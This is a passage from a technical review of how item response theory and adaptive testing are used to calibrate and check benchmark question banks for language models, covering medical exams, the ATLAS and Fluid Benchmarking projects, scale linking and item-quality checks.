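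A few items that every model missed, or that every model got right, can therefore determine how the method classifies all the models in a subdomain. If every model missed one ECG item and there was no ECG item that every model got right, that one item would outweigh the other 47, and the method would classify every model as lacking the subdomain. An item that every model got right counts just as strongly towards mastery. The shares of ECG and liver items that each model answered correctly would show whether these gaps are real.

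The profiles also hardly distinguish between models. Only six models mastered fewer than 20 subdomains. Because no model mastered the ECG or liver subdomains, the other 35 must all have mastered the same 20. These 35 models range from InternLM2-7B, a small open model, to o1.

All the differences between models come from the remaining five subdomains, some of which have very few items. Radiology and neuroscience have three each, and pharmacology has six. Five of the 41 models failed to master radiology, the most for any of these subdomains.

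To show that models with similar totals can have different profiles, Zheng and colleagues compare GLM-4.1v-9B-Thinking, MedGemma-27B and GLM-4-Air, which each answered between 1,890 and 1,914 items correctly. But MedGemma-27B and GLM-4-Air are among the 35 models with identical profiles, so only GLM-4.1v-9B-Thinking could differ from the other two.

The reported Cronbach's alpha is 0.99, but this very high reliability mostly reflects the length of the test. With 2,809 items, an average correlation between items of only about 0.035 is enough to produce it. The number of subdomains a model mastered correlated at 0.69 with its total score.

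Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on the single prompt format they used, and that multiple-choice items don't test clinical reasoning in realistic cases. They also suggest giving more weight to items where a mistake could endanger a patient. The study usefully demonstrates the method but provides little evidence of how many medical abilities language models have.

### Evidence from human medical exams

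Studies of human medical exams have much larger samples, and several have found that one ability describes the answers fairly well. Seo and Choi (2018), in *Post-hoc simulation study of computerized adaptive testing*, analyzed the answers of 3,259 candidates to the 360 items of the Korean Medical Licensing Examination. They used the DETECT statistic, which is based on the covariance between answers to each pair of items among candidates of equal overall ability. It adds the covariances for pairs in the same content area, subtracts those for pairs in different areas, and averages over all pairs. If content areas require separate abilities, the covariances should be positive within areas and negative between them, which makes the statistic large.

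DETECT was below 0.1 for the exam's eight content areas. Values below 0.1 indicate essential unidimensionality and values above 1.0 indicate sizable multidimensionality, according to *Usefulness of the DETECT program for assessing the internal structure of dimensionality* (Seo, Choi and Huh, 2017). Seo and Choi nevertheless took their result as support for treating the exam as eight-dimensional, which seems backwards. The low value shows that the eight areas don't form separate abilities, though some other grouping of the items might.

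Smaller exams have given similar results. Bhakta, Tennant and colleagues (2005), in *Using item response theory to explore the psychometric properties*, found that questions from several specialties in a British exam for fourth-year medical students mostly fit a single Rasch scale. *Development and initial validation of a computerized adaptive test prototype* reports one dominant factor in a test of a single skill, ECG interpretation. Most items loaded about as strongly on a general factor when the analysis also included narrower factors.

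Not every health exam fits this pattern. Seo and colleagues analyzed 16,085 candidates' answers on the Korean nursing licensing exam, one subject at a time, and used software to find the grouping of items with the highest DETECT value. These values ranged from 0.23 for health legislation to 1.50 for community health nursing, so even a single subject can require several abilities. The software split each subject into three or four groups, but that may be too many. In their simulations of tests with guessing and only two weakly correlated abilities, it found more than three groups on average.

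*Estimation of item parameters and examinees' mastery probability in each domain* (Choi and Seo, 2020) applies cognitive diagnosis to the same 3,259 medical candidates. For each item, the method estimates how often people without the required knowledge guess correctly and how often people with it answer incorrectly. A sample of 41 models is far too small to estimate these rates precisely for thousands of items.

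This human evidence cannot be applied to language models without a separate test. Students at the same stage have taken similar courses, so those who study hard tend to improve in every subject. Language models differ in their training data and in the purposes they are tuned for, which could separate abilities that go together in students or link abilities that don't.

The most informative comparison would use the same items for human candidates and language models. Seo and Choi published the candidates' answers to the Korean exam, so researchers with access to its 360 questions could give them to models and calculate DETECT for the same eight content areas. They would need many models of similar strength, because a wide spread in general ability could hide the differences between areas.

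## Question banks calibrated on language models

Researchers can avoid the mismatch between students and models by estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination from language models' own answers. Two projects, ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking, have built adaptive tests this way, and both come close to a full benchmark's results with a few dozen items. But the models used for these estimates may be few or closely related, and they soon become outdated. The scores also can't be compared with people's.

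### How ATLAS calibrates its items

Li and colleagues built ATLAS from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of open models' benchmark answers. They made a separate bank for each of five benchmarks: WinoGrande and HellaSwag (common sense), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods), GSM8K (math word problems) and ARC (science questions). They calibrated each bank on answers from between 3,467 and 4,680 models, and ran the adaptive test on another 386 to 521.

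Before calibration, the researchers removed items that more than 95% of models got right and items whose answers correlated below 0.1 with the total score. This left 5,600 of HellaSwag's roughly 10,000 items.

Fitting the 3PL to thousands of items at once would take too long, so each bank was split into 6 to 50 subsets that were calibrated separately. Each subset therefore had its own ability scale, with its own zero and unit. Because every model had answered every item, the models' ability estimates could be used to link the scales. Suppose the models have an average ability of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on one subset's scale, and 0 and 1 on another's. To convert items from the first scale to the second, subtract 0.2 from each difficulty and divide by 0.8, then multiply each discrimination by 0.8. This makes the averages and standard deviations match even if the subsets measure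 different abilities, so the linking can't reveal such a difference.

The table shows the results at the strictest stopping rule, a standard error of 0.1. "Error" is the average absolute difference from the whole-bank score.

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items per adaptive test | Error, adaptive test | Error, 100 random items | Misfit (RMSEA) | Item pairs with leftover correlation above 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
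| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.069 | 2.1% |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 0.048 | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.044 | 0.2% |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 0.060 | 1.1% |

With looser thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, tests averaged 30 to 37 items, close to the minimum of 30. ATLAS saves the most items when the goal is an ability score. When Li and colleagues used the scores to predict each model's percentage correct, the average error was 2.0 to 4.8 points, about the same as with 100 random items. On GSM8K, the random items had a lower error (2.6 points against 3.9).

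If the reported standard error of 0.1 were accurate, the average error would be about 0.08. The errors on TruthfulQA and ARC are consistent with that, but those on the other three benchmarks are about twice as large. Most of the excess error on HellaSwag arises because the researchers scored the short test and the whole bank by different methods. With the same method for both, HellaSwag's error fell to 0.087, but WinoGrande's was still 0.136 and GSM8K's 0.138.

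The choice of formula also affects test length. On WinoGrande, the 3PL reached a standard error of 0.1 after 70 items, and the 2PL after 198. The longer test predicted the percentage of correct answers with about half the error of the shorter one.

### How well one ability fits the ATLAS banks

The RMSEA measures how far the observed relations between items depart from those the formula implies. Values below 0.05 count as good and values up to 0.08 as acceptable, so the fit is at least acceptable for all five banks. Li and colleagues also computed the RMSEA for two fixed selections of benchmark items, MetaBench and TinyBenchmarks. The fit was poor for MetaBench on TruthfulQA, at 0.139. For TinyBenchmarks they report values between 364 and 647, so extreme that the calculation probably failed.

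The published RMSEA is an average over the subsets, so it would not reflect a second ability that separates one subset from another. Li and colleagues don't compare their one-ability model with a model with several abilities.

Li and colleagues conclude from the leftover correlations between items that local independence holds reasonably well. However, the share of item pairs with high leftover correlations is about 70 times higher for ARC than for the Chinese student exam. Items built from the same template could cause this, as they suggest, but groups of related models that share quirks could also cause it.

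Ability scores gave more consistent rankings than percentages correct. When the researchers split WinoGrande's items into random halves, the two ability rankings correlated at 0.981 and the two percentage rankings at 0.943. Rankings on MMLU's college and high-school chemistry questions correlated at 0.904 for ability and 0.439 for percentages.

### New families and newer models

Li and colleagues ran two harder tests on ARC. In the first, they calibrated the items without any of the 321 Mixtral-family models and then tested those models. In the second, they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 released later.

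| Standard error at stopping | Error, random test models | Error, Mixtral models | Error, newer models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.162 |

The item properties transferred well to Mixtral and less well to newer models, for which the errors were 31% to 50% larger. Both scores in this comparison depend on the estimated item properties, so the error in predicting the percentage correct is a more independent check. That error rose from about 3.3 to about 4.5 percentage points in both tests.

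The Mixtral result is reassuring because many MMLU items in the audit worked differently for Mixtral than for Llama models. On ARC, any such differences seem to have largely canceled out. But Li and colleagues ran these tests on only one benchmark, and about 90% of the models with a known release date came out before May 2024, so the results provide little evidence about today's leading systems.

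### ATLAS on medical subjects

ATLAS also has a separate bank for each MMLU subject, including several in medicine.

| MMLU subject | Items in bank | Items per test, standard error 0.3 | Error | Items per test, standard error 0.1 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional medicine | 218 | 10 | 0.220 | 95 | 0.044 |
| Clinical knowledge | 198 | 10 | 0.244 | 100 | 0.044 |
| College medicine | 157 | 28 | 0.171 | 100 | 0.038 |
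| Anatomy | 113 | 20 | 0.235 | 100 | 0.099 |
| Medical genetics | 87 | 55 | 0.072 | 84 | 0.024 |

The ten-item tests are impressive, since a standard error of 0.3 implies an average error of about 0.24. The strict tests are less impressive. In medical genetics, they used an average of 84 of the 87 items, so their scores could hardly differ from those of the whole bank. Each subject also has its own scale, so these results don't show whether one ability score would be enough for all subjects.

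### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the same leaderboard but left out fine-tuned, merged and distilled models, because clusters of very similar models can skew a calibration. This left 102 models.

They designed the method to track a model's progress during training. They tested six models, each at 61 to 94 points in its training, and excluded related models from the calibration. Their adaptive test always picked the most informative item and stopped after a fixed number of items. They used MMLU and the five benchmarks in ATLAS.

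The researchers measured the error in predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its score on another of the same kind, such as ARC and MMLU. They also measured noise, which is how much a score jumps between successive points in training relative to its overall change.

| Method | Items | Rank error | Rank error, adaptive test of the same length | Noise | Noise, adaptive test of the same length |
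| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random items, percentage correct | 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| Random items, ability score | 100 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| MetaBench | 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

Most of the improvement in rank error came from scoring with IRT, and most of the reduction in noise came from adaptive selection. The adaptive test was hardly better than MetaBench at predicting ranks, but it was much less noisy. With only 50 items, it also beat the percentage correct on the full benchmarks, with a rank error of 8.8 versus 9.1 and noise of 6.5 versus 23.8.

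Adaptive selection also avoided mislabeled questions. A random 100-item MMLU test contained 0.75 mislabeled items on average, while an adaptive one contained only 0.01. Mislabeled items tend to have low discrimination, so the adaptive algorithm rarely picks them.

### Why Fluid Benchmarking uses one scale per benchmark

Hofmann and colleagues first tried a single ability for all six benchmarks, but this made the scores less valid. One of their test models, Amber-6.7B, gets worse at TruthfulQA as its training continues. The single-ability model wrongly showed Amber improving, because it gave the most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. Ackerman found the same kind of filtering in simulations.

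They also tried two to five abilities within each benchmark, but the extra abilities didn't consistently improve the fit. This is compatible with the MMLU audit, where a second ability improved predictions only slightly even with 1,000 models. An effect that small would be hard to detect with 102 models.

Ai2, the institute where several of the researchers work, later built a multidimensional version called BenchMIRT. It uses 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and can separate several capabilities that contribute to the same answer.

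### Few and related test-takers

Calibrating a question bank on language models makes its item properties describe the population being tested. An item that is hard for students but easy for models gets a low difficulty, and an item that separates students but not models gets a low discrimination. The test no longer requires measurement invariance between people and models, but it still requires invariance among models.

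The main drawback is a shortage of independent test-takers. With 102 models of known ability, the standard errors for a well-matched item with a discrimination of 1 would be about 0.22 for difficulty and 0.26 for discrimination. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) found in *Growing Pains* that 25 models were too few to calibrate the Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks reliably. Predictions became reliable at about 100 models, though 25 were enough for MMLU's subjects.

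Adaptive selection makes these errors worse because it tends to pick items whose discrimination is overestimated. Suppose a bank has 1,000 items whose difficulty matches a model's ability, all with a true discrimination of 1, and the discrimination estimates have a standard error of 0.26. The 36 highest estimates would average about 1.57. A test that chose those 36 items would overstate their information by a factor of about 2.5. Ignoring the prior on ability, it would report a standard error of about 0.21 for the model's ability, when the correct figure is about 0.33. Statistical priors that pull extreme discrimination estimates towards the average, such as those in Fluid Benchmarking, reduce this problem.

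A leaderboard with thousands of models seems to solve the shortage, but many of them are versions of one another, as in the MMLU audit by Paquin and Jain. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of independent test-takers:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 3,000 language models come in families of 60, and the answers of models in the same family to an item have a correlation of 0.3 after accounting for ability. Together they provide only about as much information as 160 independent models.

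A large family of related models can also distort the item properties. If its shared base model never learned a certain fact, an item about that fact will look hard for models in general. Fluid Benchmarking limits this by excluding derived models, though this shrinks the sample. Li and colleagues don't report excluding them from ATLAS. Many test models in their main results probably had relatives in the calibration, so their Mixtral test is more informative than those results. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from data from human tests.

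### Outdated items, a shifting scale and public questions

Item difficulties calibrated on models also go out of date as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration regularly, because items that no calibration model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty. A model stronger than any in the calibration will quickly reach these items, and their difficulty estimates don't show which are harder.

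Another option is to write new items as needed. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a test that starts with items calibrated on a panel of models. If a new model is too strong or too weak for them, the test generates items near that model's level and adds them to the existing scale.

The scale's zero and unit come from the calibration models, not from people, so a score can't show whether a model would pass a medical exam or outperform a student. If next year's calibration group is one standard deviation stronger and the examiner sets zero at its average, an unchanged model's score will fall by about one unit.

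Finally, both projects use public benchmarks, so the questions may have been in the models' training data. ATLAS gives different models different items, which Li and colleagues say lowers the risk of memorization. That helps when a bank is secret, but a developer can train a model on an entire public bank. If only some of the calibration models had been trained on an item, its discrimination would partly measure exposure to the item instead of ability.

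### The same questions in other languages

Translated benchmarks directly test whether item properties carry over when only the language changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports such a test with models of under 20 billion parameters. It calibrated each language separately, using 102 models on math problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and 103 models on 400 general-knowledge items in seven languages (Global MMLU).

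Item difficulty carried over moderately between languages, with rank correlations between pairs of languages averaging 0.50 on MGSM and 0.52 on Global MMLU. For discrimination, the average was only about 0.10 on both. Imprecise estimates were not the main reason, at least on MGSM, where discriminations estimated from two separate halves of the models correlated at 0.61 within the same language.

An adaptive test depends heavily on discrimination to select items, so its weak transfer affects the selection. The researchers chose the most informative half of the Global MMLU items in one language and used it to rank held-out models in another. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.877 when they chose items with the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, but 0.777 with the 2PL and 0.729 with the 3PL. On MGSM, the correlation was about 0.95 or higher with all three.

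The study also tested individual items for DIF relative to English. It used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors to put each pair of languages on one scale, then tested the rest. On Global MMLU, 31.8% of the tested items showed DIF, with an average shift in difficulty of 1.50 logits. Swahili raised the overall percentage a lot, since 69% of its items showed DIF, compared with an average of 24% for the other five languages. On MGSM, 48.3% of the tested items showed DIF.

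| Global MMLU domain | Items with DIF | Average shift in difficulty (logits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanities | 23.5% | 1.19 |
| Medical | 25.9% | 1.44 |
| Other | 28.2% | 1.25 |
| Business | 32.6% | 1.84 |
| Social sciences | 35.3% | 1.62 |
| STEM | 45.1% | 1.66 |

Medical items were among the more stable, but a shift of 1.44 logits is still large enough to change an even chance of a right answer to about 81% or 19%. Some of the average shift is estimation error, because the researchers averaged absolute differences, which come out above zero even when the items' difficulty has not changed.

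The models also seem to have been too alike on Global MMLU. In the typical combination of language and domain, the half of the items chosen with the Rasch model ranked the models exactly as the full set did, while a random half gave a correlation of only about 0.70. This is probably because nearly all the models gave the right answer, or nearly all gave a wrong one, on each item left out. Such items provide little information about difficulty, so the figures for Global MMLU are less certain than one would expect from a sample of 103 models.

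### Joining a human scale and a model scale

To compare models with people, researchers could link a scale calibrated on models to one calibrated on students. ATLAS links its subsets through models that answered all of them, but no test-taker belongs to both the student group and the model group. The link therefore has to come from anchor items that both groups have answered. A simple method matches the average and spread of the anchors' difficulties:

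A = SD of model difficulties / SD of student difficulties

B = average model difficulty − A × average student difficulty

An ability θ on the student scale becomes Aθ + B on the model scale. Suppose the anchor items' difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the student scale, and a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the model scale. Then A is 0.8 and B is −1. A model with an ability of 0.6 on the model scale is at the level of a student with an ability of 2 on the student scale.

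Zhou and colleagues explain that difficulties estimated from models' answers tend to be shifted and compressed compared with those for people. This conversion can correct the shift with B and the compression with A, but it cannot correct a change in the order of difficulty. The formulas also produce a result however poorly the two sets of difficulties agree. If the correlation were 0.40, as in the Spanish exams, the converted difficulty of a single anchor in this example would typically be off by about 0.44.

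With 20 anchors, such errors would average out to about 0.1 if they were random. The greater risk is that the anchors as a group are unusually easy or hard for models. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), which links calibrations from different periods, calls the necessary assumption aggregate invariance, meaning that individual anchors may change but the set as a whole must not. The answers alone can't confirm that this holds between people and models, because they can't reveal a shift that is the same for every anchor.

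Using weaker models doesn't necessarily produce better anchors. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that neither smaller models nor more random answers matched human response patterns closely enough. It also notes that high-stakes item banks are usually confidential, which limits the human data available for linking.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses published human test results to define scales for reasoning, knowledge and other capabilities. Each level corresponds to the share of the world's population that would succeed at items of that difficulty. With a base of 10, for example, one person in 1,000 would succeed at level 3. The levels describe difficulty for people, so a model's level is hard to interpret if items at the same level differ widely in difficulty for models.

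### Adding items and models without moving the scale

Recalibrating a whole bank whenever new items arrive shifts the scale, so older scores are no longer comparable. Fixed-parameter calibration, a standard method in human testing, prevents this. Habba and colleagues adapted it to language models with a multidimensional 2PL:

1. Calibrate a first dataset on a group of reference models.
2. Sort its items into clusters with similar properties and keep one item from each cluster as an anchor.
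3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate its item properties while holding the anchors' properties fixed, then choose anchors from it too.
4. Give each new model only the anchors, estimate its abilities, and predict its results on the full datasets.

Models tested earlier don't have to answer the new items, and adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. With 100 anchors per dataset, predictions were within 2 to 3 percentage points on average, about as accurate as full recalibration. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the predicted ranking correlated at 0.94 with the true one, compared with 0.91 for random items. On MMLU, the method ranked models better than random items did only when it used very few anchors.

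The errors were much larger when Habba and colleagues chose anchor items only for their high discrimination, because those items covered only a narrow part of the bank.

Holding the anchors' parameters fixed leaves any errors in them uncorrected. If developers train new models on the anchors and every anchor becomes one unit easier, the new models will appear one unit more able than they are. Any new items calibrated on those models will then appear one unit harder than they are. The experiments by Habba and colleagues couldn't reveal this drift, because they simulated the passage of time by adding existing datasets in random order.

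## Checks an item bank needs before adaptive scores can be trusted

Calibrating a bank on language models removes the mismatch between students and models, but it doesn't correct wrong answer keys, supply missing hard items or separate two abilities that the bank mixes. A test builder has to check for each problem separately, starting with faulty items, which distort every later statistic. The checks below need a pilot in which a sizable group of models answers every item. Most of the usual thresholds come from human testing, where thousands of people answer each item, and some are unreliable with a hundred models.

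### Wrong keys and faulty items

Hardy and colleagues list four kinds of bad item: those with a wrong key, those with faulty grading, ambiguous ones, and those that test something other than the intended skill. All four tend to weaken an item's correlation with the rest of the test. A wrong key can even make the correlation negative, because models that answer correctly are marked wrong.

The simplest check is the correlation between an item and the total score. Li and colleagues used 0.1 as the cutoff for ATLAS. Hardy and colleagues used a statistic called the signed isotonic R² on MMLU. For each pair of items, it measures how much of the variation in answers to one item can be explained by a never-decreasing function of answers to the other. The value is given a minus sign if the two items are negatively related. An item's score is its average over all pairs that include it, and the items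 with the lowest scores are the most suspect.

They tested it on three AI benchmarks with known bad items, using models' answers from the HELM leaderboard, and on two human tests. The table shows how often each statistic ranked a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. The last column gives results for a pilot science test with 20 items and 106 respondents.

| Statistic | High-school math | GSM8K | MMLU, five subjects | Human science test |
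| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| Average correlation with each other item | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| Correlation with the total of the other items | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| 2PL discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.917 |

The other human test had 31 items, 7,780 respondents and a single bad item, which all four statistics ranked first. In a harder trial, Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 models and 200 items from each AI benchmark. The new statistic had the best average rank among the more than 100 statistics they compared.

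The new statistic has a small advantage over an ordinary average correlation on the AI benchmarks. This is expected, because for items scored right or wrong, the statistic is essentially the squared correlation with its sign kept. Earlier statistical flagging also identified some of the known bad items, which could favor similar statistics.

The method ranks items for human review but sets no cutoff. If the scores of good and bad items are roughly normally distributed, then at an accuracy of 0.87 reviewers would find about three-quarters of the bad items by reading the worst-ranked fifth of the list, which is 563 items in the Chinese bank.

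The statistic assumes that one ability dominates the test, so it can also flag good items that measure something else. Suppose a bank has 90 recall items and 10 calculation items. Items of the same kind correlate at 0.3 and items of different kinds at 0.1. A sound recall item scores about 0.082 and a sound calculation item 0.017. A faulty recall item whose correlations are half the normal size scores 0.020, so all ten calculation items score lower than the faulty one. If the builder checks each kind separately, the sound items score 0.09 and the faulty one 0.02. Hardy and colleagues recommend this approach for tests that measure several abilities.

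For the same reason, builders shouldn't delete flagged items automatically. An expert should read each one and then correct the key, rewrite the item, remove it or keep it. After correcting a key, the builder has to rescore the pilot and recalibrate.

### Difficulty range

Next, the builder has to check whether the bank has enough items at the ability levels of the models being tested. The relevant statistic is the information available at each ability from only as many items as one test can use. The total for the whole bank would be misleading, because no model answers every item. To reach a standard error of 0.316 without a prior, for example, a 40-item test needs items that together provide 10 units of information at that ability.

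A high share of right answers in the adaptive test is a quick warning sign that the item bank may be too easy for the model. When a model gets 85% right on items with a discrimination of 1, each item provides about 0.13 units of information about its ability, about half the maximum of 0.25. The strongest models in the Chinese trial had this problem, with scores up to 2.42 and no item harder than 1.44.

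If the range is too narrow, the builder can write harder items and calibrate them on strong models. Otherwise the report should say only that the score is above the range's upper limit, such as "above 1.5", because the bank can't support a more exact number. Items that no calibration model solved shouldn't count towards the range of a bank calibrated on models because, as Hofmann and colleagues warn, the calibration can't distinguish their difficulties.

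### Dimensionality on models' answers

The builder has to repeat the factor analysis on the language models' own answers, because a dominant factor in students' answers doesn't show that one ability is enough for models. Under common rules, one ability is enough if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second, or if the typical leftover correlation (SRMR) is below 0.08. It is more informative to compare how well one-ability and several-ability statistical models predict held-out answers. The comparison should include a group of language models of similar strength, since a wide range of strength can hide a second ability.

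In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) set a minimum factor loading of 0.30 for MedIRT items, so the factor explains at least 9% of the variation in each item that passes. A cutoff like this can find weak items, but it doesn't test whether one ability is enough.

None of these rules shows how much a second ability would change the scores. For a test in which each item measures one of two abilities equally well, an uneven mix adds an error of roughly

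extra error ≈ d × √(2 × (1 − r))

where d is how far the mix departs from the plan, r is the correlation between the abilities, and each ability has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the builder will let this error raise the standard error from 0.316 by at most a tenth. The extra error must then stay below about 0.146. If the share of recall items can drift by 30 percentage points, the abilities have to correlate at 0.88 or more. If the selection rule holds the share to within 10 points, one score is precise enough even when the abilities are unrelated, though it still can't show which of them a model is good at.

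### Local dependence

The standard check for local dependence is Yen's Q3. For each answer, the builder subtracts the formula's predicted probability of a right answer from the item's score, then correlates the residuals between pairs of items. Li and colleagues adjusted the Q3 values for their average and used cutoffs of 0.20 and 0.30. No more than 0.6% of pairs in any ATLAS bank exceeded 0.30. Zheng and colleagues computed a second local-dependence statistic for the students' answers in the Chinese trial, and no pair exceeded their cutoff of 5.

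A fixed cutoff of 0.20 needs a large sample. With 100 independent models, the estimated correlation between two unrelated items has a standard error of about 0.10, so roughly 2% of unrelated pairs will exceed 0.20 by chance. In a bank of 300 items, that is about 1,000 falsely flagged pairs out of 44,850. With thousands of independent models, hardly any unrelated pairs would exceed the cutoff.

When two items really are dependent, because they describe the same patient or come from the same template, the builder can set the selection rule to give each model at most one of them, or score the two together as a single item with several possible marks.

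### DIF between people and models, and between model families

A check for differential item functioning (DIF) compares each item's difficulty in two groups, here people and models. It matters most if the bank's difficulties come from student data or if the report compares models with people. The nursing exam board uses a cutoff of 0.5 logits and a significance level of 0.0001 for its own DIF check.

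Few groups of models are large enough for that rule. Even if the student difficulties had no error, detecting a difference of exactly 0.5 logits at its significance level would take about 300 independent models, assuming a well-matched item with a discrimination of 1. About 75 would be enough at the usual 0.05 level, but then around 140 sound items in a bank of 2,815 would be flagged by chance. With fewer models, it is better to estimate how much the difficulties vary across the whole bank than to judge single items.

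Comparisons between model families need the same care and even more models, because the item difficulties estimated for both groups are uncertain. A family that does unusually badly on a whole topic may lack a separate ability, so the builder should first match the models on every ability that the dimensionality check found.

If many items behave differently for people and models, the builder should recalibrate on models and give up direct comparisons with people. If only a few do, they can stay in the bank but shouldn't serve as anchors for linking scales. Using students' item values unchanged for models also adds uncertainty, called linking error, that the usual standard error leaves out. *Linking error estimation in fixed item parameter calibration* (Robitzsch, 2025) covers this error in large-scale assessments. To estimate it, a builder can rescore the models on repeated random draws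 of items and see how much their average score changes.

### Item fit

Item fit is how closely an item's curve matches the answers models give. The builder groups models by ability and compares the share of correct answers in each group with the share predicted by the curve. For example, models with an ability of 1 should have a 73% chance of correctly answering an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. If only 20 of 40 such models answer correctly, the share is more than three standard errors below the prediction.

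Li and colleagues measured the formula's overall fit with the RMSEA, counting values from 0.08 to 0.10 as marginal and higher values as poor. The RMSEA tests the bank as a whole, so a good value can hide individual items that fit badly.

Item fit statistics are poor at finding wrong keys, at least with few models. In the trial with 50 models and 200 items, the standard infit and outfit statistics gave wrongly keyed items average ranks between 80 and 111, compared with 13 for the signed isotonic R². Fit statistics are more useful for choosing a formula. If weak models do better than the 2PL predicts on many hard items, the bank probably needs a guessing floor. If only a few items misfit, the builder can drop them.

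### Stability across calibration samples

To check whether item properties are stable, the builder splits the sample of models in half, calibrates the bank on each half and correlates the two sets of estimates. There is no agreed cutoff for this correlation, because it depends on the number of models. For example, if each half has 50 independent models, and the standard deviation is 1 for true difficulties and 0.3 for true discriminations, sampling error alone would limit the correlation to about 0.91 for difficulty and 0.40 for discrimination. Difficulty estimates can therefore look very stable even when the discrimination estimates are mostly noise.

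Comparing item difficulties between random halves of the models is also too lenient a check if both halves contain versions of the same model. In the MMLU audit, difficulties agreed much better between random halves than between early and recent models. A builder should keep each model family within one half, and also compare difficulties between older and newer models.

Item properties can also change while a test is in use, for instance when developers train models on leaked items. Glas's *Quality control of online calibration in computerized assessment* compared three statistics for checking whether answers from an adaptive test still fit the item values. One, the cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until their total is too large to be chance. In simulations, the statistics had moderate to good power to detect shifts in difficulty and guessing. Items that drift need to be recalibrated,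 and leaked items should be removed from the bank.

### Capitalization on chance

Unstable discrimination estimates do more harm in an adaptive test than in a fixed one, because the computer tends to pick items whose discrimination is overestimated and then stops too early. Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance. According to *Ensuring the future of computerized adaptive testing*, selecting the most informative items also favors items whose guessing floor was underestimated.

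Wim van der Linden and Cees Glas made the first major study of this in adaptive tests in 2000. *Computerized Adaptive Testing: The Capitalization on Chance Problem* (Olea, Barrada and colleagues, 2012) summarizes their results. They started with a bank of 100 items from a Dutch test of English. Items calibrated on small samples appeared more often in the adaptive tests, especially those calibrated on only 250 people, while items of below-average discrimination hardly appeared. A larger bank could worsen the problem, because it gave the computer more items to choose from whose discrimination had been overestimated by chance. In some conditions, 20-item tests from a bank of 1,200 items had larger errors than tests with a lower ratio of bank size to test length.

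Olea and colleagues ran simulations with banks of 197 and 788 items, calibrated on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 simulated people. They compared adaptive tests with tests of the same length whose items were chosen at random. Over wide ranges of ability, the adaptive tests overstated their precision by as much as 40%. The overstatement was greater with smaller calibration samples and larger banks.

The smallest of these samples, 500 people, is several times larger than the sample of 102 models used in Fluid Benchmarking. The ATLAS samples are nominally much larger, but many of their models are related. Capitalization on chance may have contributed to the larger-than-expected errors in the strictest ATLAS tests.

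The Chinese bank's discriminations were estimated from tens of thousands of students, so they should contain little luck of this kind. But a similar effect appears if they don't carry over to models. The computer gave mid-range models items with discriminations of roughly 1.25, which is near the highest in the bank. If those items had only an average discrimination of 1 for models, a reported standard error of 0.316 would actually be about 0.4.

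There are several remedies:

- The builder can calibrate the bank twice, on separate groups of models, and use one set of values to choose items and the other to compute the score and its standard error. van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, also propose a form of cross-validation.
- The computer can pick the item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate and ignore discrimination. In an earlier comparison that Olea and colleagues cite, this gave almost unbiased estimates of precision, but it makes the test less efficient.
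- The computer can choose items almost at random at first and give more weight to information as the test goes on.
- The builder can use statistical priors in the calibration, as in Fluid Benchmarking.

The builder can test the reported precision directly by giving each pilot model two adaptive tests with no items in common. If both scores have a reported standard error of 0.316, they should typically differ by about 0.45. Larger differences suggest that the reported errors are too small, though an uneven mix of topics between the two tests would also make the scores differ more.

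### Content quotas and compulsory items

An adaptive test picks its items one at a time, which makes it hard to guarantee that the finished test has the right mix of content. Van der Linden (2005), in *Capitalization on item calibration error in computer adaptive testing*, describes three kinds of solution. The simplest, spiraling, alternates between content categories in proportion to their quotas. For a 40-item version of the Chinese exam, the quotas might be 17 preclinical items, 17 clinical ones, and 6 on preventive medicine and medical humanities. The computer would choose the category furthest behind its quota, then the most informative item in it. A more thorough method, the shadow test, works by assembling a complete test that meets every quota each time a question is due, then asking the best unused item from that test.

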